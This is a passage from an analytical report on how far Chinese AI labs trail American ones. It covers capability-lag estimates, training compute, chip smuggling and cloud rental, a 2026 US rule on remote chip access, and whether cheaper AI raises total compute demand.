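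Developers' own comparisons make their models look even better. Moonshot published 35 benchmarks for K3, of which 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also beat Fable 5 on some benchmarks, though it handles only text. DeepSeek estimates a shorter lag for its V4 model than CAISI does.

| Models | Who measured, and how | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
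| Open models since January 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

All these lags are measured between public releases, which hides part of the American lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, whereas Z.ai waits only days to release a model. Like Lambert, scaling01 presumed that OpenAI and Anthropic already had stronger models than the ones they were selling.

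Measuring the lag backward also gives a shorter figure than measuring it forward. If the leader's effective compute grows faster than the follower's, the follower will need more time to reach the leader's present level than has passed since the leader was at the follower's present level. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of about 9 to 14 months.

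At the start of December 2026, Mint still put Chinese developers only around six months behind. The figures since 2023 do not clearly show the gap widening by the six months that the simple version of the multiplier argument predicts. But estimates for 2026 models range from about one month to eight, so an increase of a few months could easily go undetected.

### Training compute, model by model

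Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside the index scores. The scores in the table below all come from a single edition of the index. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative because neither developer discloses them.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute ($10^{24}$ operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
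| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 33 | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

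The Chinese models R1 and K2 Thinking took almost the same amount of compute, but K2 Thinking, released less than ten months after R1, scored 5.7 points higher. Over about the same time, American models gained 8.6 points, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1. Chinese models therefore gained two thirds as much as American ones without larger training runs. Most of the Chinese gain must have come from better methods, including whatever the laboratories learned from the outputs of American models.

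This is the access effect, which both arguments predict. They differ on whether Chinese laboratories are more efficient than American ones at the same date. The table's closest thing to a direct test compares an Alibaba model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released within two weeks of each other. The two took nearly equal compute, and Alibaba's scored 5.6 points higher. But OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b away while selling GPT-5, so it had little reason to put its best methods into the free model. The comparison therefore shows only that Alibaba was more efficient than OpenAI was with the model it gave away.

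xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used almost 90 times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1 and got a slightly lower score. Epoch AI thinks both Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size. R1 reasons at length before it answers, which also helps its score. Depending on the American model one picks, the gap in training compute in late 2025 was about 16-fold (GPT-5 against K2 Thinking) or about 120-fold (Grok 4 against K2 Thinking).

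In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the gap in training compute had grown, but not dramatically. It weakly guessed that the gap in total compute had changed little, and that this had kept the capability gap about the same. This fits the multiplier argument but conflicts with Azhar and Petrovic's figures, in which the national compute gap more than doubled. Epoch AI says it lacks good data on laboratories' total budgets, so the disagreement is hard to settle. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has also sounded unsure. Epoch AI quotes him as saying the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening", but months later he told Musk that a Chinese company would soon match Anthropic's best model.

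Epoch AI expects the compute gap to grow in the near term, because American companies are building data centres that will each hold millions of chips. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

### Where China's compute comes from

China's total compute includes lawfully bought chips, domestically made chips, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the sum at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

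Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the low end is close to what indictments and investigative reporting had already documented.

Renting American computing capacity through the cloud was lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. King (2026) argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be raising China's total compute by more than 60 percent.

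These figures are fairly consistent. Epoch AI's numbers imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful purchases and its own factories. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones and then raising the sum by King's 60 percent gives about 3 million, close to ChinaTalk's total. The Institute for Progress gives lower shares, which Mint reports as nearly a quarter for remote access and a further fifth for smuggled chips.

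Rented and smuggled chips accounted for about 45 percent of China's compute based on the Institute's shares, and nearly 60 percent based on Epoch AI's and King's figures. Without these chips, the American advantage in compute would have been 1.8 to 2.4 times as large as it was.

For this reason, lags measured up to 2026 are weak evidence of how controls would work without leaks. Anyone who cites Kimi K3 as proof that ingenuity can replace chips must first show that Moonshot lacked the chips. Defenders of the controls can't rely on this record either, because leaks were part of how the controls worked in practice and can be used to explain away any result.

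With the growth rates used above, removing both channels would lengthen the lag by three to five months, and removing rented chips alone would lengthen it by two or three. These effects are small compared with the differences between indexes. The estimates also assume that losing chips would hurt all Chinese laboratories equally, but some of them trained their flagship models abroad and would lose far more than the national average.

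### The rule of November 2026

In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close the rental market for advanced chips with a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, "wherever located", that the sender knows will give a "significant volume of computing power" to a Chinese company. It covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, including those that get access through an intermediary. The Bureau will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban such sales outright.

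The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. A data centre that begins to serve Chinese customers on this scale after receiving its chips will need a licence. Centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

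Chip exporters must now also get a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the official measure of a chip's speed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

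A laboratory with 750 H100s could run experiments and train a model like DeepSeek's V3. V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 155 days on 750 chips as fast as the H800. V4-Pro took about three times as many operations and would need 15 months, so the threshold rules out training a current flagship in a reasonable time. A company might also rent several small clusters that share no work, which would help with experiments and serving users but not with a single large run.

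The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that the rule contradicts the Bureau's earlier advice on cloud services, and that the Bureau had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, apparently believing it needed the legislation.

### First effects

Daniel Nishball of the consulting firm SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Bankers were already reconsidering a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to ByteDance. Tencent expects delays to its Hunyuan models, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases.

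In mid-November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that the company was moving compute from users to training. A laboratory with too few chips has to choose between serving people today and building its next model.

But the shortage began before the rule. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3 in July and limited use again in October after it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that research had slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly for lack of compute. Existing rental contracts did not need licences until February, so chips already lost can explain only part of the delays that companies announced in November.

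The effects will differ between companies. Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, while unprofitable smaller laboratories face a much worse outlook. Companies that build applications on other people's models have hardly noticed the controls, according to an education company's founder cited in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. This is consistent with the view that controls matter less to firms that need only a fixed level of capability.

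Some laboratories are looking for new routes to compute. Industry insiders told the Journal that Chinese companies were exploring using local firms in the United States and Europe with no obvious link to China, but the insiders thought clusters large enough for training would be hard to find. A Chinese consultant suggested to Mint that middlemen might lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan.

### Training on Huawei's chips

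The Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. V4 had probably relied on Nvidia chips, and the leading Chinese labs had still preferred Nvidia for the most intensive early stage of training. Alibaba's chief executive has said that the next generation of its Qwen models is being trained on chips the company designed.

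If DeepSeek succeeds in training V5 on Huawei's Ascend processors, it will have replaced one supplier's chips with another's, which would show that the controls had failed to limit China's supply of compute. It would support the substitution argument only to the extent that DeepSeek's software made up for the weaker hardware, as its scheduling did for the H800's slow links. Outsiders could judge this only if DeepSeek published the number of chips and the training hours, as it did for V3 but not for V4.

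The Journal reports that Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, well short of demand. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress that Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips, while American production would come to about 6.9 million. Feith also says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Dividing 750,000 by five to eight gives 94,000 to 150,000, which is within the Institute for Progress's range.

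Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting very large numbers of them, using its experience with telephone networks. Many of its chips are in a data centre in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. According to an Epoch AI analysis cited by the Journal, that centre has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the United States.

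Chinese production of AI chips should grow. The bank UBS estimates that domestic chipmakers could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to Mint. Because that figure is a share of Chinese purchases, it could rise just because foreign chips stop arriving. Factories also face limits that better algorithms do not remove. Only a fifth of the HBM3 memory that the Chinese company CXMT produces is usable, and SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has trouble buying the tools to expand.

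### Observations that separate the two arguments

Most of the evidence fits both arguments. Under either one, Chinese laboratories would match an older American model with a fraction of its compute, and could still complain about chips. A stable lag of around half a year would also follow from the multiplier argument if the compute gap had stayed the same, as Epoch AI guesses it has.

The lag has not clearly lengthened even though the national compute gap apparently grew from threefold to eightfold, which favours the substitution argument. The multiplier argument is still consistent with this if shared efficiency now grows about tenfold a year, which would reduce the expected lag to about the seven months that Epoch AI measured. Training on American models' outputs could also have shortened the lag. The four- to sevenfold efficiency advantage that Azhar and Petrovic estimate would explain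 the short lag too, but the lag can be explained without it.

The evidence would be better if China's compute grew much more slowly than before. If China's compute kept tripling every two years while American compute grew 2.8-fold a year, and the two sides were equally efficient, the lag would lengthen by about three months a year. If the new rule and stricter enforcement against smuggling stopped China's compute from growing, the lag would lengthen by about six months a year.

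One year of that would be hard to detect, since two indexes can differ by nearly four months on the same model. After two years the lag would be about a year longer than it is now, and even these measures could detect that if someone scored the old and new models in the same edition of one index. If the lag were still around six months at the end of 2028, with Chinese compute verifiably flat and American models closed to imitation, that would be strong evidence that efficiency can replace chips.

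## Whether cheaper capability raises total demand for compute

A chip did far more useful work in 2026 than in 2023, yet every Chinese laboratory that Azhar and Petrovic visited wanted more chips. The fourth premise of the multiplier argument, that people use so much more capability when it gets cheaper that they need more chips in total, would explain this. If the premise is right, efficiency gains make a chip shortage worse for a laboratory that cannot buy more; otherwise, they should eventually ease it.

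### Jevons and coal

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had risen sharply after James Watt's steam engine, although the engine needed less coal for each task. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, summarises his explanation that better engines made energy from coal cheaper, so people used more of it. The rise in use that follows an efficiency gain is called the rebound effect. When it is larger than the saving, total use rises, which is called the Jevons paradox.

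Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied the idea to AI in January 2025, when investors were selling Nvidia's shares because they believed DeepSeek's methods would reduce demand for chips. Microsoft had an interest in calming them, since it was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. Whether the paradox occurs depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price.

Suppose a unit of compute costs $r$ and does $A$ units of AI work. A unit of work then costs $r/A$, if sellers pass on the whole saving. Economists measure buyers' response by the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. With a constant elasticity, buyers want

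$Q = D\left(\frac{r}{A}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$

units of work, where $D$ stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of firms that have adopted AI. The compute needed is $Q/A$, so

$C = D\,r^{-\varepsilon}A^{\varepsilon-1}$

If $D$ and the price of chips stay the same, compute rises with efficiency only when $\varepsilon$ is above 1. The table shows the effect of a tenfold efficiency gain.

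| Elasticity | AI work bought | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 0.7 | 5× | 0.5× |
| 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |
| 2 | 100× | 10× |

At a demand elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises AI use about fivefold but halves the number of chips needed. A large rise in use is therefore not enough to show that the Jevons paradox has occurred.

The result also depends on how much sellers cut their prices. If efficiency rises tenfold but a company cuts its price only fivefold and keeps the rest of the saving as profit, compute use rises by 12 percent at an elasticity of 1.5, instead of more than tripling.

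### Computers, phones and workers

Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's essay on DeepSeek, agrees with Nadella's conclusion but rejects the comparison with coal. Economists dispute whether the paradox applies even to modern energy markets, where most studies find that the rebound is smaller than the saving. The effect also varies by resource. Using water more efficiently has often led people to use more of it, while better fuel economy in cars tends to cut costs without increasing total fuel use. Barnett concludes that only evidence about AI itself can settle the question.

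His own test, the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods described earlier, gives the same answer as the condition above. If AI takes a share $s$ of a buyer's fixed budget and the elasticity of substitution is $\sigma$, the price elasticity is

$\varepsilon = \sigma + s(1-\sigma)$

which is above 1 exactly when $\sigma$ is above 1.

Barnett's main precedent is the computer. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1 percent by 2000. That share fell after the dot-com crash, and Barnett put spending on all computing hardware at about 0.6 percent of GDP in early 2025. He interprets this to mean that computing was a gross substitute for other goods until about 2000 and has been a gross complement since.

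He suggests that the market became saturated. People bought mobile phones and then better ones, but they had little use for a second phone. The same could happen with AI. Once almost everyone has a good model for routine tasks, a method that halves the compute needed to run it would mostly reduce the number of chips in use.

Barnett argues that AI would be an exception if it could replace workers. Wages make up about 60 percent of American GDP, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware, and employers would move some of that money to AI as it became cheaper than staff. Better algorithms would then increase spending on chips by making AI cheaper than staff sooner.

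The argument depends on how well AI replaces workers, and the evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tested six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, points to customer service in the Philippines, where the number of call-centre workers nearly doubled in a decade although AI can automate 86 percent of their tasks (Rogelberg 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). He argues that cheaper calls lead companies to serve more customers. But most of that decade passed before AI could hold a conversation, so the growth is weak evidence of what current models will do.

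Some companies already spend on AI at the scale Barnett imagines. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, said that compute cost his team far more than its employees did. The consultancy Bain expects companies to eventually spend 30 percent of their operating budgets on AI tokens and 70 percent on staff. However, Nvidia's engineers are not typical customers, and Bain has a reason to predict such changes because it advises companies on them.

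Demand could also saturate if there were too little suitable work for AI. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the data centres under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be enough work for them. If there were not, the elasticity would fall below 1, even though AI could replace people in the jobs it did do.

### How buyers respond to price

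*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, 2025) estimates the price elasticity of demand for language models from purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can use hundreds of models. The estimate has to account for differences in quality. Better models cost more and attract more users, so a simple comparison of prices and use makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

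The researchers addressed this by comparing companies that host the same open model. Anyone with enough chips can download such a model and sell access to it, and hosts often charge different prices. The researchers collected 32,539 daily observations of price and use, along with each host's speed and other features. The elasticity was 0.55 when they compared all models, 1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model, and 1.11 when they also accounted for lasting differences between hosts.

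The estimates are just above 1, but the paper interprets them as evidence against a short-run Jevons effect. A host that cuts its price wins customers from other hosts of the same model, and those customers may not use any more AI than before. The market-wide elasticity must therefore be lower. The stricter estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. OpenRouter automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts, so part of the measured response comes from its software rather than customers' decisions.

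There is also a bias in the other direction. Firms take months or years to build products around AI, so day-to-day price differences miss much of their response. Demirer and colleagues leave open whether a Jevons effect occurs over longer periods.

Other estimates vary widely. The last column below applies the formula to a tenfold efficiency gain.

| Source | What it measures | Elasticity | Compute after a tenfold gain |
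|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* (2026) | Different models on OpenRouter | 0.05–0.07 | 0.11–0.12× |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open model | 1.08–1.11 | 1.2–1.3× |
| whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* | Use within a model on OpenRouter | About 1 | About 1× |
| *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) | Early Amazon cloud computing, 2013 | 1.2 | 1.6× |
| *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* | Later cloud studies | 0.5–0.94 | 0.32–0.87× |
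| *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) | Computer simulation | 1.42 | 2.6× |

*State of AI* has the same problem as Demirer and colleagues' simplest comparison, because it plots use against price for models of very different quality. It warns against treating the pattern as causal. The cloud figures cover rented computers of all kinds. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* collected them from other studies for lack of a known estimate for the matrix multiplication that AI chips perform. The simulation is not evidence about real buyers, since its result follows from its assumptions.

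Excluding the simulation and the comparison across models, the estimates range from 0.5 to 1.2. A tenfold efficiency gain could therefore cut compute use by two thirds at the low end of that range or raise it by more than half at the high end.

Companies with fixed AI budgets behave as if their elasticity were exactly 1. Rogelberg reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. If a company spends up to its cap whatever the price, halving the price doubles its use but leaves its spending the same, so it needs as many chips as before.

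### What a completed task costs

Buyers want finished work, and tokens are only a way of measuring it. A model that reasons at length may use many times more tokens than an older one on the same question. The price per task can therefore stay constant or even rise while the price per token falls.

Several studies find that the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen very quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold annual fall, based on the cheapest way to complete a task across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. These figures apply to a buyer whose needs stay the same and who always switches to the cheapest supplier.

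Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the whole market instead. He matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale based on benchmark scores and estimated how the price per token changed for models of equal ability. It fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with estimates from about 29 to 59 percent depending on how he corrected for errors in the benchmarks. Individual models' prices hardly moved, so nearly all of the fall came from better models released at similar prices. The price for equal ability did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

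The first version of *The Price of Intelligence*, published in August 2026, made the stronger claim that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models raised token use faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew the claim in November. His token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had applied to every earlier month, so his data could not show whether a model's token use had changed. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models on the lowest-cost frontier in Epoch AI's study. The revised estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall and cannot be used to test Epoch AI's 13-fold figure.

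The best evidence therefore suggests that the cost of any fixed task has fallen steeply, but prices have fallen much less for buyers who always want the newest model. The business school IMD notes that OpenAI's first reasoning model cost $60 per million tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but followed no clear trend for flagships because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

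In 2025, buyers mostly used the savings to get better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed about the same that year, while the typical model's score on an index of ability rose from 0.30 to 0.44. In 2026, some buyers began to economise. Fortune (2026) reported, using data from the payments company Ramp, that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Frontier models' share of their use dropped from about 53 to 45 percent between early August and September.

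Ramp's figures are compatible with Zhu's flat index, because a company that moves simple tasks to a cheaper model pays less per token even if no model has become better value. The switch also saves compute, so part of the fall in price per token came from weaker demand for the best models.

Token prices can also be a poor guide to what a task costs. The Signal, a newsletter, describes a test of 246 tasks by the research company AlphaSense in which American models completed complex work for less money than Chinese models, despite higher token prices, because they needed fewer tokens and steps. If that result is general, comparing token prices exaggerates how much cheaper Chinese models are to use.

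### Cheaper use and the race for better models

Use of AI has grown so quickly that many observers consider the Jevons paradox proven. Bain estimates that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token consumption grew by 450 percent. Spending therefore rose about 2.75-fold. Slok calls the pattern "Jevons paradox in action".

The lower price alone could explain that growth only if the elasticity were about 2.5, twice the highest estimate from actual purchases. With an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price would have multiplied use by 2.1, so the other 2.6-fold increase must have come from something else, which the formula represents as a rise in $D$. Models became able to do work that they could not do at any price before, more companies adopted them, and agents, which carry out a task in many steps, used far more tokens than chatbots. Bain partly attributes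 the growth to agents and to companies that upgrade instead of keeping the savings.

Efficiency still causes some of the rise in $D$. Better methods produce better models (the performance effect) as well as cheaper ones, and better models attract new users. Whether this growth counts as a rebound depends on the definition. If a rebound includes only people's response to a lower price, the evidence for a Jevons effect in AI is weak. If it also includes demand for capabilities that would not otherwise exist, the effect is probably large, but nobody has measured it.

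Laboratories also buy compute to stay ahead of one another. Suppose two laboratories divide a $40 billion market in proportion to their effective compute. In the standard economic model of such a contest, each does best by spending $10 billion on compute. A method that doubles the efficiency of both doesn't change their shares, so each still does best by spending $10 billion unless the method also enlarges the market. If the market doubles to $80 billion, each spends $20 billion.

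Competition helps explain why spending has kept rising as methods improved. Barnett notes that spending on AI chips rose more than a thousandfold during a decade in which efficiency also improved quickly. He is right that this contradicts the idea that better algorithms must reduce investment, but it doesn't show that better algorithms caused the rise, because rivalry between companies and a growing market would have raised spending anyway.

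The growth continued through 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The investor Tomasz Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026 and still expected to have too little capacity to meet demand. Nvidia had shipped about seven million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025, and Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, doubled the compute it delivered between the second and third quarters of 2026.

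These totals do not separate compute for serving users from compute for developing models, but OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison. As noted earlier, its R&D compute spending was due to rise 1.8-fold in 2025. If its total compute spending tripled that year, as the longer trend suggests, spending on serving users must have grown faster than spending on research. But better models also attract users, so lower prices do not explain all of the growth in serving.

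Companies are also buying nearly everything that chipmakers can produce, and Epoch AI describes demand as continuing to outstrip supply. During such a shortage, chip sales depend on how fast factories can expand and are weak evidence of how many chips buyers would want at a given price. As long as a queue remained, sales would have been much the same whether the elasticity was 0.9 or 1.5, but chip prices and the length of the queue would have differed.

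### A laboratory that cannot buy more chips

The condition derived above assumes that buyers can get as many chips as they want at a constant price. Export controls remove that assumption for Chinese laboratories. If the amount of compute is fixed at $\bar{C}$, extra demand cannot increase it and instead raises the value of each chip. Solving the earlier equation for $r$ gives

$r = \left(\frac{D\,A^{\varepsilon-1}}{\bar{C}}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$

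Here $r$ is the value to the laboratory of one more unit of compute, even if it cannot buy one. The table shows how $r$ changes when efficiency rises tenfold and everything else stays the same.

| Elasticity | Value of one more chip | Price of a unit of AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.37× | 0.04× |
| 1 | 1× | 0.10× |
| 1.1 | 1.2× | 0.12× |
| 1.5 | 2.2× | 0.22× |

If the elasticity of demand is below 1, efficiency relieves the shortage. When the laboratory's chips can do ten times the work, buyers want less than ten times as much, so each missing chip matters less than before. If the elasticity is above 1, demand grows more than tenfold and each missing chip matters more.

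This is a version of the earlier test of whether efficiency complements chips. At an elasticity of 1, value rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so an extra chip adds the same value whatever $A$ is. At an elasticity of 1.5, value rises as $E^{1/3}$.

Growth in demand matters more than its price elasticity. If each chip does ten times as much work and demand at any given price also grows tenfold, the laboratory can sell ten times as much work at the old price. Each chip then earns ten times as much, whatever the elasticity.

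Users also compete with research for chips. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and uses half to serve customers and half for research and training. Over a year, its engineers halve the compute needed per token, and the laboratory halves its price. Demand grows 5.5-fold, as in Bain's figures. Serving everyone would then take 13,750 chips.

A laboratory free to buy chips would add 8,750 and keep 5,000 for research. Its revenue would rise 2.75-fold, in proportion to the chips serving its customers, and would help pay for the added chips. A laboratory limited to 10,000 chips could not meet all the demand even if it stopped training. If it kept 5,000 for research, it could meet only 36 percent.

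The laboratory could also raise its price until demand fell to what it could supply. With an elasticity of 1.1, it would have to charge about 25 percent more than a year earlier, even though each token took half as much compute to produce. If it faced competition, a smaller rise might be enough, because customers with other suppliers would leave well before the price rose that far.

The efficiency gain still helps the chip-limited laboratory, which serves twice as many tokens as before with the same chips. But its competitor serves 5.5 times as many, learns from more users, and has the money to expand its research.

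Newer chips widen the gap further. In a Huxiu essay, Azhar and Petrovic compare a rack of 72 of Nvidia's latest chips with an equivalent cluster of H100s from three years earlier. The new rack generates text in real time 30 times as fast and uses a twenty-fifth of the energy per request. Epoch AI estimates that global capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, because running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Chinese laboratories cannot lawfully buy these systems, so comparing raw operations understates how far they trail in serving users.

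### Price rises and rationing in China

China has many users to serve. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that in February 2026 it processed more than twice as many tokens as the main American and European suppliers, which processed about 4,000 trillion a month. Even on the lower official Chinese count, China processed roughly as many tokens as those suppliers, with about an eighth of American compute.

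The token volume shows that Chinese companies have to serve heavy ordinary use with few chips. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, alone has about 100 million daily users. But the volume doesn't measure Chinese efficiency, because Chinese services may use smaller models, which need less compute per token, and American companies put much of their compute into research. The Chinese and American counts may also cover different things.

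In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Pro, its larger model, and began charging more at busy times. The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, are from The Signal.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| After, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| After, at peak | $1.32 | $3.96 |

The price of output rose more than fourfold at peak times. Electricity companies charge by time of day for the same reason, to move some demand to hours when equipment would otherwise be idle. A company that could add chips cheaply would have less need for peak pricing. At about the same time, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, one of its smaller models, by 80 percent, according to an article that Tunguz cites.

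DeepSeek may have raised its prices for reasons other than scarcity. It had begun to look for outside investors in May, after years of funding from its owner, and investors like to see higher margins. Tunguz writes that AI companies in general were moving from subsidised prices to profitable ones. Even at its peak rate, V4-Pro's output cost about a sixth as much as that of Claude Opus 4.6, so DeepSeek may have found that it had been charging too little.

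The price rise is stronger evidence of scarcity when combined with the rationing at Moonshot and DeepSeek described earlier. Moonshot turned away paying customers in July, just after releasing its best model, so it was probably short of capacity. Hardware prices are further evidence of scarcity. The threefold rise in the mainland price of H200 servers in the year to October was larger than the rise the table above gives for a tenfold efficiency gain at an elasticity of 1.5. But growing demand and China's own import restrictions probably both contributed, so this price doesn't measure the elasticity either.

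Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, which lets them reach more people without using more of their own chips. Other companies can run the models in their own data centres, and individuals can run small versions at home. Azhar and Petrovic report 85 million downloads of a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 from Ollama, a service for running models on personal computers. When others run its models, a laboratory earns nothing from the use and collects none of the data that its own users would have provided.

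## What each argument implies for chip controls

People who agree about how fast algorithms improve can still disagree about export controls because they have different goals for the controls. Hampton made this point ten days before DeepSeek released R1, writing that if algorithms let China build strong models with few chips, the controls might still achieve enough, depending on whether relative or absolute capability matters. A government may want to stay ahead of a rival, prevent it from gaining a particular capability, or slow it down for a few critical years.

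### Keeping a lead

If the aim is to keep a lead over a rival, the value of chip controls depends on whether efficiency gains spread. If they do, controls that reduce the rival's share of the world's chips protect that lead. Most defenders of the controls start from this argument.

Heim and Lin made this case for RAND on 5 February 2025, nine days after Nvidia's shares fell. They answered the claim that controls backfire by arguing that American companies also try to save compute, that scarcity limits experiments as well as encouraging efficiency, and that controls need time to take effect. They also argued that if less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the industry. The start-up comparison is a good reply to the view that scarcity is a net advantage, but it is weaker against the claim that ingenuity makes up for part of the loss, since start-ups also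 lack money and staff. Heim and Lin wanted the government to ban the H20 and give the Bureau of Industry and Security more technical staff.

*DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls need time to work. It also argues that they limit China's total compute but cannot stop any single project. New generations of chips take two to three years to reach users, so a performance limit fixed in 2023 excludes better chips every year, while the chips that Chinese companies stockpiled become outdated.

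The think tank also argues by analogy that if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. That would be true only if people then drove more than ten times as far, and Barnett found that fuel economy is one of the cases in which savings usually do not raise total use. The argument for protecting a lead does not need the analogy, because it depends only on the ratio of one side's compute to the other's.

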